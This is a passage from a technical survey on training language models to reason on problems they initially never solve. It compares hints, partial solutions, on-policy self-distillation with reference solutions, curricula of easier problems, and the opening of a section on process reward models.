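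They address this by weighting each guided attempt by the ratio of its probability without the guidance to its probability with it. Xia and colleagues use the same comparison to measure hint reliance, so here too a success that relies heavily on the hint gets little credit. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method beat plain GRPO by 3.9 points on average.

Like Xia and colleagues' penalty, the correction has the weakness that it removes nearly all the benefit of guidance on zero-success tasks. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average weight of a successful attempt is $p/q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the success rates without and with guidance. In the ten-step example with seven steps given, this is 0.0006% divided by 2.7%, so a guided success keeps about 1/4,600 of its credit, and the update consists almost entirely of penalties for failures. The algorithm they run is milder because it weights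 each token separately. They also tested prefixes on less extreme hard problems, with an average success rate of 9.1% before any guidance.

Li and colleagues' model also had about 1.5 billion parameters and benefited from partial solutions, so size alone can't explain the failures that Agrawal and colleagues found. If the overlap explanation is right, whether a model writes long, self-checking reasoning may matter more than its size, but nobody has varied the two separately.

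### Training on the solution itself

A more obvious way to use a reference solution is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce it. When Qu and colleagues did this with whole solutions, pass@1 on the hard problems was only 2.0%, and the model's AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Written solutions are usually short and leave out the false starts and checks that the model relies on when it reasons. Over several passes, the model memorised the solutions, and its attempts became too alike to find anything new. When training stopped earlier, the model couldn't write reliably in either the solutions' style or its own.

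Their second version kept POPE's prefixes but followed each with a correct ending that the model had sampled itself. This did less harm but still scored only 5.1% on the hard problems, compared with 13.6% for plain reinforcement learning. It isn't clear whether these scores include reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues say in one place that both versions do, but in an appendix they present that combination as a further experiment. The appendix experiment barely improved on plain reinforcement learning in the number of hard problems solved.

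Another option, used by LUFFY, is to add the reference solution to the group of sampled attempts. This guarantees a success in every group, so GRPO always has something to learn from. But the update then pushes the model hard towards text it would almost never write. Qu and colleagues couldn't get this to train stably on their problems, so they report no score for it.

These results are evidence against training a model that already reasons well to imitate terse solutions, but not against demonstrations in general. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* includes runs in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference solutions. Fine-tuning the model on prefixes of Gemini's solutions that the model had completed itself, followed by reinforcement learning, beat POPE at pass@8 on the training problems, but POPE remained ahead on new ones.

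### A few lessons from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use few demonstrations. They sample 256 attempts at every training problem to find the edge of the model's ability. They choose 20 to 43 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts or not at all, and a teacher model writes a solution to each. They tell the teacher to check its work halfway through and look at another approach, which makes the solutions closer to a model's own reasoning than to a textbook proof. After fine-tuning on these solutions, the model trains with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. They run the whole cycle three times.

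Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 test problems within 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable after training. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

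Some of the starting scores look too low. Cai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at pass@1 and 16.7% within 256 attempts. Li and colleagues report that a much smaller DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.7% on single attempts at the same contest. A tight limit on answer length could explain the low scores. If so, training may have taught the model to finish sooner rather than to solve new problems.

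The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are easier to believe. On MATH-500, its pass@256 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after plain reinforcement learning and 88.0% with Cai and colleagues' method. But they never ran the same curriculum without the teacher's solutions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the 60 solutions Llama received and how much from the choice of problems. They also don't name the teacher.

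### What the source contributes

POPE is closer to self-training than imitation is, because the model samples every token it trains on, but its guidance still comes from someone who has solved the problem. Qu and colleagues find a useful prefix by testing the model, but they only have to test points along one solution they know is correct. Without that solution, they would have to do the full search from the ten-step example.

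Plain reinforcement learning accounts for 13.0 of the 14.9 points that POPE gained in pass@1 on the hard problems, and 25.5 of the 35.1 points in pass@16. The prefixes contributed the remaining 1.9 and 9.6 points, at least when the model trains on hard problems alone. None of these experiments used a prefix from an unrelated solution as a control, so we can't tell whether the content of the prefix matters or whether any change to the prompt would lead the model to try something different.

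*Reuse your FLOPs* instead takes its prefixes from successful attempts saved from earlier sampling or training. Including the compute used to find those attempts, the method reached the same training reward twice as fast as fine-tuning on them and then running reinforcement learning. If the model being trained wrote the attempts, the method needs no stronger source, but the model must have solved each problem at least once, as with Zhu and colleagues' restarts.

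Open problems have no complete solution from which to take a prefix, but they often have partial results. A mathematician who didn't know how to finish a proof could still supply its beginning as a prefix, if a proof checker verified the model's completion. But nobody would know in advance whether that beginning could be extended to a full proof, and if the model failed from it every time, GRPO would again have no learning signal.

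## Learning from a copy of the model that has read the solution

Hints and partial solutions make success more likely, but GRPO still needs at least one success before it can learn anything. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) removes that requirement. The model in training, called the student, attempts a problem without help. A frozen copy of the model reads the reference solution and then the student's attempt, and training moves the student's predictions towards the copy's. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method for mathematical reasoning.

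### How the copy teaches

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In OPSD, only the student writes. The copy reads the problem $x$, the reference solution $s$, an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, and the student's attempt $y$. At each position in the attempt, it gives its own probabilities for the next token. The loss is the average gap between the two sets of predictions:

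$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v}\pi_0(v\mid x,s,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_0(v\mid x,s,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_0$ is the copy, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the attempt before position $t$. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the student and the copy assign the same probabilities.

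In the bakery problem, the right step is to take a third of the 18 unsold rolls, and the common mistake is to take a third of all 48. Suppose the student has written "a third of" and gives "48" a probability of 80% and "18" a probability of 20%. The copy, which has read the solution, gives them 10% and 90%. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is the student's probability minus the copy's, which is +0.7 for "48" and −0.7 for "18". Training therefore makes "48" less likely and "18" more likely. This correction doesn't depend on whether the attempt reaches the right answer, so even if every attempt at a problem fails, OPSD still corrects the student wherever the copy disagrees with it.

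The loss contains no reward, so training needs no verifier. But nothing checks whether agreeing with the copy makes the student's answers correct, whereas STaR at least discards reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained with OPSD on one attempt per problem, of at most 1,024 tokens, and with GRPO on eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. For Qwen3-1.7B, 100 steps of OPSD raised the average on three contests from 37.1% to 42.5%, while GRPO's best was 37.7%. For Qwen3-8B, OPSD raised the average from 61.8% to 63.4%, while GRPO's best was 64.0%. A more powerful model wrote the solutions that the copy reads, although Zhao and colleagues say the method needs no external teacher.

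Zhao and colleagues cap each term of the inner sum because connecting words produced much larger gaps than mathematical tokens. The cap affects how to read later results, because a capped term stays constant when the student's probability changes slightly and so has no effect on training. In the bakery example, the term for "18" is $0.9\log(0.9/0.2)$, or about 1.35, and the default cap is 0.05. Taken literally, the formula drops this correction and pushes the student slightly towards "48". The student would then learn mainly from small disagreements with the copy and miss the places where the solution changes the copy's predictions most.

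### The thinking-mode confound

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length in a separate block before answering. With thinking off, they skip that block but may still show some steps. Zhao and colleagues got their best results when the student trained with thinking off and the copy had thinking on. The copy then had two advantages over the student, the solution and the thinking mode, and either could explain the student's improvement.

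Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, separated them by training some students with a copy of the model that saw only the problem. The table gives average accuracy on five recent contests. The students trained for 100 steps and, like the untrained models in the second column, were tested with thinking off.

| Model | Untrained | Copy saw the solution | Copy saw only the problem | Untrained, thinking on |
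|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7% | 8.5% | 9.9% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% | 36.1% | 44.7% | 62.5% |

For the two larger models, letting the copy read the solution removed much of the gain. Qiu and Agarwal call the pattern reasoning arbitrage, because the student improves in its weak mode by learning from the same model's strong mode. The solution did give a small early advantage of 1 to 2 points at step 20. When the test allowed thinking, the smallest model scored 41.6% if the copy had read the solution and 39.0% if it had not, while the difference for the larger models was under a point.

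A cleaner test turns thinking on for both the student and the copy. If the copy saw only the problem, the two would start as the same model with the same input, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. Any effect of training must therefore come from the solution. In this setting, standard OPSD left the three Qwen models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their untrained scores after 100 steps. Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts whatever a copy would predict from the solution without seeing the problem, left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. The solution can therefore help, but the benefit is small and depends on this discounting.

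The cap on the loss doesn't explain the damage from standard OPSD. Qiu and Agarwal trained OLMo-3-7B-Think, a non-Qwen model, without a cap. From a starting score of 55.8%, it fell to 52.4% when trained with the ordinary copy and rose to 58.5% when trained with the purified one.

### Where the information gets lost

Qiu and Agarwal's audit checks four stages: whether the copy can use the solution (source), whether the solution makes the copy's predictions more useful (encoding), whether the student learns from those predictions (transmission), and whether the student applies what it learned without help (expression).

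In the test of the source stage, the copy wrote its own attempts at competition problems it had failed 12 times out of 12, with thinking on for the new attempts. There were 111 such problems for the smallest model, 44 for the middle one and 35 for the largest.

| Model | Problem only | With another problem's solution | With the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
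| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |

The copy clearly uses the solution, and the middle column shows that the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. But a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the supplied solution, and only 46% were derivations in their own right. On a second dataset those shares were 10% and 88%, so the amount of copying depends a lot on the problems.

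The reference solution also helped the copy recover from a student's mistake. When Qwen3-8B continued an attempt that already contained an error, it reached a valid solution 63.0% of the time without the reference solution and 88.5% with it. But copies with the reference solution flagged only 13% to 26% of flawed attempts when Qiu and Agarwal asked whether the attempt contained an error so far. These figures somewhat exaggerate the weakness, because replies without a readable verdict counted as wrong. Still, a copy can use the reference solution to work out the right answer without locating the student's mistake, which is where the student needs correction.

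The copy's token probabilities showed the same weakness in the encoding tests. Reading the solution changed them in every setting, but in most settings they differed from the student's about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. In another test, the student wrote four continuations from a point just before an error. For the smallest model, choosing the continuation with the highest probability under the copy relative to the student raised the success rate by 5.7 points over choosing by the student's probabilities alone. For the other two models, the changes were +0.7 and −1.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

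The transmission stage bears most directly on zero-success tasks. Qiu and Agarwal trained students for about 16 passes over problems they had failed in all 12 attempts with thinking off. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose by 25 to 48 points. But some of those problems had probably seemed impossible only because of bad luck or grading errors, so Qiu and Agarwal repeated the training on problems where two judges confirmed that all 16 attempts had failed. After that training, only 3% to 7% of the students' attempts were correct, while the same students solved 62% to 78% with thinking on. These tasks were therefore zero-success only with thinking off, and training transferred little of the model's thinking-on ability to that mode. However, the problem sets were small, and 16 passes over them came to only 6 to 30 updates.

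For the expression stage, GPT-5.6-Sol marked errors in failed attempts and wrote instructions for repairing them. The copy then wrote corrections, and the student trained on those directly. The student got better at predicting corrections on new problems, but it recovered from errors no better than a student trained with standard OPSD. Training on corrections alone lowered the contest average by 7.3 points for the 4B model and 2.4 for the 8B model. This was a small pilot with 20 to 25 test problems, and the untrained models already succeeded in about nine of ten attempts.

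### Six versions of every solution

A full solution might be the wrong thing to show the copy. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) prepared six texts for each of 5,319 problems, ranging from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace. All six end in the same correct answer and differ only in how much reasoning they show. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with thinking off under a copy with thinking on, and was then tested with thinking on. Before training, it solved 80.2% of attempts at the 384 test problems.

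| What the copy read | Average length in tokens | Gain over untrained, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.7 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.4 |
| Gist of the method | 76 | 2.2 |
| Key points | 284 | 2.8 |
| Clean solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

Using no reference produced more than half of the best gain, and using a wrong answer did almost as well. The clean solution increased the gain by 1.3 points over no reference, but the difference was no longer significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons. On three outside contests at step 50, the full trace produced an average gain of 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 for no reference.

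The full trace helped Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B more clearly. At step 50, the student whose copy had read the trace scored 2.0 points higher than the student whose copy had read nothing extra. By step 100, both scored below the untrained model, though the trace-trained student had lost less. The advantage at step 50 reversed when the students were tested with thinking off, where the trace-trained student scored 10.6 points lower than the other.

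Zhang and colleagues' results also fit the thinking-mode explanation. Qwen gained most on problems that it had failed in all four attempts with thinking off but could already solve 62% of the time with thinking on. When students trained with thinking on, all three kinds of reference tested produced losses at step 50 instead of gains.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, report that Qwen3-8B did at least as well when the copy it learned from lacked the correct solution. When the copy used thinking mode, the student averaged 59.4% on four mathematics benchmarks if the copy had the solution and 60.3% if it didn't. With thinking off for both student and copy, the student averaged 59.5% when the copy had correct solutions and 67.6% when it had solutions to other problems. The untrained model scored 35.6%.

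These results don't show that wrong solutions are better teachers. Shrestha and Tessier ran each condition once, and in the runs with thinking off they capped each term of the loss at 0.0000001. If the cap works as the published formula implies, it removes nearly every push towards the copy, and what remains reinforces tokens that the student already rates higher than the copy does. The 67.6% may therefore have little to do with what the copy taught. Correct solutions did help some of the smaller students whose copies used thinking, on three contests at 4B and two at 1.7B.

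### Leakage of the supplied solution

Part of the copy's guidance depends on information that the student will never have. Suppose a solution opens with an unusual substitution that nothing in the problem suggests. The copy will favour that substitution because it has read the solution, but the student sees only the problem. Unless the student finds its own reason to try the substitution, it can match the copy only by memorising the step.

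*MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) measured how much the copy depends on the particular solution it has read, by comparing how much it raises the probability of that solution and of a different correct one. The copy strongly favoured the one it had read. Averaging the predictions of several copies, each with different parts of the solution hidden, narrowed the gap. Training on that average brought Qwen3-4B to 67.7% on three contests, against 62.7% for standard OPSD. Both methods use the solution, so the comparison supports hiding parts of it but doesn't show how much the solution contributed.

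Leakage may also make students overconfident. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the field, describes relative performance drops of up to 17% in models trained to think at length. The proposed cause is that a copy with the answer gives low probability to words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to stop checking its work. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by reducing or removing the training loss at such words. The students' use of them barely changed and their accuracy didn't improve, though these students had trained with thinking off.

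*Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard OPSD student mentioned a reference solution, answer key or hint that wasn't in the prompt in 2.2% of its attempts at new problems. The rate fell to 0.4% when the copy read a guide instead of the solution. Before training, a 35-billion-parameter model creates each guide by rewriting the solution as a list of starting facts, goals, constraints and steps.

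### When the right information helps

The same experiment contains some of the best evidence that relevant information can matter. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.8% on three contests before training, 61.7% after standard OPSD and 64.3% with the rewritten guides. When each guide came from another problem of similar type, difficulty and length, the score was 61.8%, the same as before training. The scores come from the best checkpoint on each benchmark, which inflates the results of every trained model. On the 23 contest problems that the untrained model had failed in 12 attempts, the guides did no better than plain GRPO. Both led to at least one success on three problems, and standard OPSD did so on two.

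Robert and Qader report a larger gain from critiques aligned with the student's attempt. A critic model repeats the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones, and the copy of the model reads the result. This scored 5.3 points above OPSD with reference solutions and 16.1 above GRPO. A reference solution changes the copy's predictions throughout the attempt, including where the student was right. An aligned critique changes them mainly at the errors, which provides the error-specific information the audit found missing. However, the critic is a further source of supervision, and the 5.3-point gain is over OPSD with reference solutions, not OPSD without a reference.

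In another comparison from the review, a stronger model taught a weaker one. The student scored 63.0% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, when the teacher had no extra information, 71.3% when the teacher had step-by-step hints, and 59.5% when it had the final answer. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it at test time. This would explain why hints and critiques work better than bare answers. It fits less well with Zhang and colleagues' results, where the answer alone worked about as well as the full trace.

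### Measuring what a source contributed

These controls test whether a student improved because of what the solution taught it, and they can give very different estimates. In the error-recovery test, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66.0% of the time with the problem alone, 51.0% with another problem's solution (a shuffled reference) and 88.5% with the correct solution. The correct solution therefore adds 22.5 points over no reference but 37.5 over a shuffled one. The 15-point difference arises because the irrelevant text lowers the success rate, so a shuffled reference can make the correct one look more valuable than it is. Removing the reference avoids this problem but also shortens the prompt and changes its format; running both controls separates these effects.

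Putting a wrong answer in an otherwise unchanged prompt is a narrower control, because it tests only whether the answer has to be right. Robert and Qader also ask for equal computing budgets and for tests outside the Qwen family, since even random rewards can raise Qwen's scores. They cite repeated AIME tests in which the same model's scores varied by up to 15 points.

The control also has to cover the trained student, because a copy can make good use of the solution while the student gains nothing from it. The correct solution raised the 8B copy's success rate from 0% to 59% on problems it had repeatedly failed, so testing only the copy would suggest that the solution is a powerful source of supervision. But with thinking off, students of copies with solutions scored 8.6 points lower than students of copies without them.

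OPSD without a reference needs neither solutions nor an answer key, so it could run on problems that nobody has solved. But its signal comes from the difference between the model with thinking on and the model with thinking off. In Qiu and Agarwal's contest tests, students with thinking off scored well below the untrained model with thinking on. When tested with thinking on, students trained by copies without a solution beat the untrained model by only 0.5 to 2.7 points after 100 steps. These experiments give little reason to expect the copy to help with a problem that the model fails even with thinking on.

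## Adding easier problems chosen by people

A curriculum, meaning a choice or ordering of training tasks, adds other problems, whereas hints, partial solutions and copies of the model that have read the solution add information about the hard problem. The model practises tasks it can sometimes solve, in the hope that what it learns will lead to a first success on the hard one. The evidence is divided. In one controlled experiment, easier problems enabled a model that had no successes to solve the hard task, while in another they slowed the model's progress.

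### Four methods that failed on a graph search

The first experiment uses Prakash and Buvanesh's star-shaped graphs. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the version with ten branches of ten nodes. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names the centre and the tip of one branch, and the model has to write out the path between them. A program can generate these graphs at any size, and solving them requires no theorems or other outside knowledge. A model that picked one of the ten branches at random and followed it correctly would be right one time in ten, so Qwen must also have had trouble following a branch to its end.

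Four training methods left the success rate at zero. The first was plain reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO. The second, VinePPO, samples three continuations before and after each step and credits the step if the success rate rises. The third, progress rewards, is similar but uses a separate model, called a prover, to write the continuations. The fourth was the best-of-N objective already described, which rewards any success in a group. VinePPO and progress rewards produced no step scores because every continuation failed. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, so the implementations weren't simply broken.

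Prakash and Buvanesh then supplied provers that could do the hard task. One had trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes and solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The other had trained on an equal mix of those graphs and the hard ones, and solved about 85%. With these provers, about 50% and 60% of the step scores, respectively, were no longer zero, but the model in training still never succeeded, and its output often decayed into repeated characters or words.

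Prakash and Buvanesh believe that the provers behaved too differently from the model they were meant to guide. The provers may also have been too strong, since a prover that recovers from most mistakes can't show which steps were mistakes. Each prover had four tries from every point, and a model that solves 65% of graphs can succeed at least once in four tries up to 98.5% of the time.

The prover that reached about 65% on the hard task had never trained on a graph with ten branches, so its improvement from zero came entirely from practice on smaller graphs.

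### Which easier graphs helped

When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed easier graphs into the training set in equal proportion, plain reinforcement learning could solve the hard task, but only with the right kind of easier graph.

| Easier graphs in the mix | Solved the hard graphs? | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | yes | the model learned both sizes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | no | it often checked two branches, then answered |
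| 5 branches of 2 nodes | no | it looked up the target in the list of connections |
| All three kinds | yes | the average reward reached 1.0 |

In the two failed runs, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mix and none of the hard half. Branches of two nodes require no search, because the count includes the centre and the target is therefore always directly connected to the centre. A model trained on these graphs showed no sign of backtracking on larger ones.

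The explanation for the two-branch graphs seems incomplete. If the model had followed two of the ten branches correctly, it would have found the target a fifth of the time, and reinforcement learning could have built on that. The model probably also failed to follow the longer branches, possibly because it had little practice at long searches. A full search of a two-branch graph covers only 8 nodes beyond the centre, compared with 20 in the five-branch graph and 90 in the hard one.

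These two mixes serve as controls. They added as many easy problems as the successful mix did, and the model earned plenty of reward on them, but it still did not learn the hard task. The successful mix's benefit therefore came from what the model learned from the five-by-five graphs.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which will help. But their full mix contained the five-by-five graphs, which worked when used alone. The mix's success shows that the unhelpful graphs did no serious harm, but not that variety can replace the right kind of problem.

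### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues tried the same idea on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems together with 256 that it initially solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first than when it trained on them alone, but then levelled off at a lower level. Adding problems that it initially solved about 60% of the time gave even worse results.

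A larger share of easy problems also made the model less reliable on the hard ones. Adding 256 easy problems cut single-attempt accuracy on the hard set from 13.6% to 8.2%, as the POPE results above showed, and adding about 1,000 cut it to 2.2%. With the largest mix, the model still solved 25.1% of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Adding POPE's solution prefixes to that mix raised single-attempt accuracy to 14.0% and pass@16 to 36.4%.

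Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to ray interference, a term from research on training one model for several tasks at once. Reinforcement learning gets the most signal from tasks that the model already solves sometimes. The quantity $p(1-p)$, which limits the expected gain from one update, is 0.21 for a problem with a 30% success rate, about 37 times the 0.0057 for a problem with a 0.57% success rate. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, the easy problems largely determine how it changes, and the changed model then writes the next attempts at the hard ones. If the hard problems need different changes, progress on them stalls.

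Some of the loss may simply be due to fewer attempts at hard problems. Only about a fifth of the problems in the largest mix were hard, so they would have received about that share of the attempts in a run of the same length. An experiment with two problems helps separate the explanations. When the model trained on one hard problem alone, it often got no reward until a lucky success, which it then reinforced quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made learning much slower. Adding a related one slowed it less, although the two easy problems had similar starting success rates and took up the same share of training.

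It is unclear whether adding the related easy problem was better than training on the hard problem alone, because the paper's main text describes a slight speed-up but a figure caption describes many more training steps. Qu and colleagues also measured relatedness by comparing numerical representations of the problems' wording, and two problems can have similar wording but need different methods.

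Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. The model's pass@128 on OlympiadBench was 68.8% before training. Training for 512 steps on easy problems lowered it to 66.4%, and training on the full range of difficulty lowered it to 67.9%, while training on hard problems alone raised it to 69.9%. These differences are small, and the hard set excluded problems that the model still couldn't solve after training.

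Leaving out the easy problems also made the model gradually forget how to solve easier ones. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the hard-only run to 2,048 steps, the model's overall pass@128 fell, even though it kept getting better at problems it couldn't solve before training.

### Whether the easy task exercises the missing skill

The two main experiments differ in how much the model could learn from the hard problems alone. On the star graphs, the hard task gave no signal, so there was no progress for the easier graphs to interfere with. Many of the problems in Qu and colleagues' hard set were only nearly impossible, and plain reinforcement learning was already making progress on them, so adding easier problems could interfere with that progress.

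The experiments also differ in how much the easy and hard problems have in common. The same search procedure solves every star graph, and a larger graph just needs more search, whereas a problem in number theory may share very little with one in geometry.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse the case where hard tasks repeat the same kind of step more often. If $\Delta$ measures how reliably the model gets one step right, the training signal from a task with $L$ steps is roughly proportional to

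$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The first factor is close to the success rate, and the second shrinks as the model masters the step. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It solves 33% of five-step tasks, 3.5% of 15-step tasks and 0.04% of 35-step tasks. If it attempts each task in groups of eight, about one group in four contains a success at 15 steps, but only about one in 300 does at 35 steps. Training on the short tasks makes each step more reliable, so the model soon solves 15-step tasks often enough to learn from them. It can't do the same with 35-step tasks until it has nearly mastered the short ones, and by then it has little left to learn from the short ones.

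The same pattern appeared when Huang and colleagues trained language models to multiply whole numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% within 100 updates when trained on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for 1,000 updates on five-digit numbers. When the training mix had small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the longer ones one after another. With larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, it stayed at zero on the longest. Easy problems helped because they trained the same steps the hard ones needed.

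Practising individual steps may still not be enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations. The first often improved on single operations but not reliably on sequences, while the second did well on both. The gap was widest on tasks that required combining results from several branches of a calculation. On the larger of these tasks, the version trained on single operations scored close to zero, even though it was nearly perfect at each operation.

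*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on unseen chains of four functions by 10 points, to 14.8%, but training on chains of three raised it much more.

A good easy problem may therefore be a small version of the whole task. The five-by-five graph requires the model to follow branches, back up and try others. Graphs with two branches require little choice between branches, and graphs with two-node branches don't require the model to follow a branch. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test whether the model can combine these parts into a full search, which would mean using those two kinds of graph together without the five-by-five graphs.

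### Training in stages

If tasks of different difficulties interfere with each other, they can be introduced in turn. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.8-27B, which learned to control simulated robot arms without demonstrations. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the untrained model succeeded in about 2% of attempts at three groups of tasks and 0.4% at a fourth, LIBERO-Long, whose tasks take longer. After 148 training steps on the first three groups, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts at LIBERO-Long, which it had not yet trained on. After LIBERO-Long was added to the training set, the rate rose to 53.2%.

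They then moved to RoboDojo, a different simulator with a two-armed robot, and chose the two tasks that gave the strongest signal after the LIBERO training. That training had raised success from 10.7% to 39.9% on one task and from 13.0% to 17.0% on the other. Training on the tasks themselves raised it to 71.2% and 78.8%.

As with the star graphs, most of the improvement on LIBERO-Long came before the model had trained on it. But Tang and colleagues didn't compare this with training on all four groups from the start, so the benefit of the order is unknown. The success rate before any training was also 0.4%, not zero, so about one in 32 groups of eight attempts would have contained a success.

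In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested programming problems designed as stepping stones. They asked GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model from OpenAI, for simpler versions of hard problems. In one chain, the hard problem is to find, for every point on a map, the narrowest angle that contains the directions of all its outgoing routes. The medium problem is to find the narrowest angle that covers a list of compass bearings, and the easy one is to find the angle between two bearings.

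They compared 1,012 such chains with the same number of unrelated easy, medium and hard problems, matched for difficulty. Qwen3-8B-Base solved more of the medium and hard training problems when they belonged to chains. The advantage on outside programming and mathematics tests was marginal, and was clearest when training moved abruptly from one level to the next. When all levels stayed in the mix throughout, the easy problems dominated, which is consistent with ray interference.

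The usual order from easy to hard wasn't clearly the best. In a further experiment by Sancaktar and colleagues, starting with medium problems and moving towards easier ones gave better results on medium-difficulty test problems than the usual order, though perhaps no better than training on medium problems alone. Starting with the hardest problems made results vary much more between runs, because early progress depended on rare successes.

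The right level of difficulty also changes as the model improves. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) repeatedly measured the model's success rate on grade-school word problems and selected problems by their current difficulty. Average accuracy over three runs was 64.5% when training stayed with medium problems, 65.9% when it moved one level harder, and 64.1% when it moved another level harder. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a curriculum can increase difficulty too much as well as too little.

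### What the curriculum designer supplies

A curriculum of easier problems reveals less about a hard problem than a hint or partial solution to it does. A five-branch graph, for example, doesn't reveal the path through any particular ten-branch graph. The designer contributes by choosing the problems, and how much knowledge that takes depends on where the easier problems come from.

Adding easier problems can take very little expertise when the task has a difficulty setting. For example, a program can generate multiplications with three digits, then four, then five, and calculate the answers, without anyone knowing how a language model might learn to multiply or which step it gets wrong. The designer still has to choose the right settings. Star graphs have two, the number of branches and their length, and adding easier graphs didn't help when either was reduced to two. The gaps between levels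 also have to be small enough that progress on one level helps with the next.

Some programs can create problems of increasing difficulty from ones that have no difficulty setting. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with four billion parameters scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on the originals. No expert has to arrange the steps, but the original problems need known answers. The method also makes harder problems from existing ones, so it can't produce easier steps towards a particular hard problem that someone wants to solve.

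For a single olympiad problem, an expert usually has to find the easier problems that lead to it. A useful easier problem might isolate one lemma or a special case, and recognising which one matters often requires knowing the solution. Sancaktar and colleagues' chains depend on this kind of knowledge even though a model wrote them. GPT-OSS writes a working program with each problem, and running that program produces the expected test outputs. The model in training never sees the program, but its curriculum comes from GPT-OSS, which could already do the task.

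Measuring success rates replaces some of this expertise. It let Tang and colleagues see when the model was ready for new tasks without knowing how a language model could perform them. But a success rate shows only whether the model can learn from a task. The model could learn from the two-branch graphs, but nothing it learned from them was useful for the hard task.

An open problem can have easier versions. A mathematician who can't prove a conjecture for every whole number can often state it for three, four and five, and a proof checker can mark the attempts. However, the general proof may need an idea that none of the small cases requires. Including more kinds of special case makes it more likely that one of them exercises the missing skill, but the model may then get less training on that one.

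## Process reward models and where their partial credit comes from

Partial credit changes how training scores a model's attempts rather than changing the problems it practises, as a curriculum would. Suppose eight attempts at a hard problem all end in a wrong answer, but the first half of one attempt is correct. With an outcome reward, all eight score 0, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. If the correct half earns some reward, that attempt scores above the group's average, and training makes its steps more likely.

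A process reward model (PRM) gives partial credit by scoring the intermediate steps of an attempt. It is usually a language model trained on labelled steps, so its scores depend on how a person or program decided which steps were good.

### Two meanings of a good step

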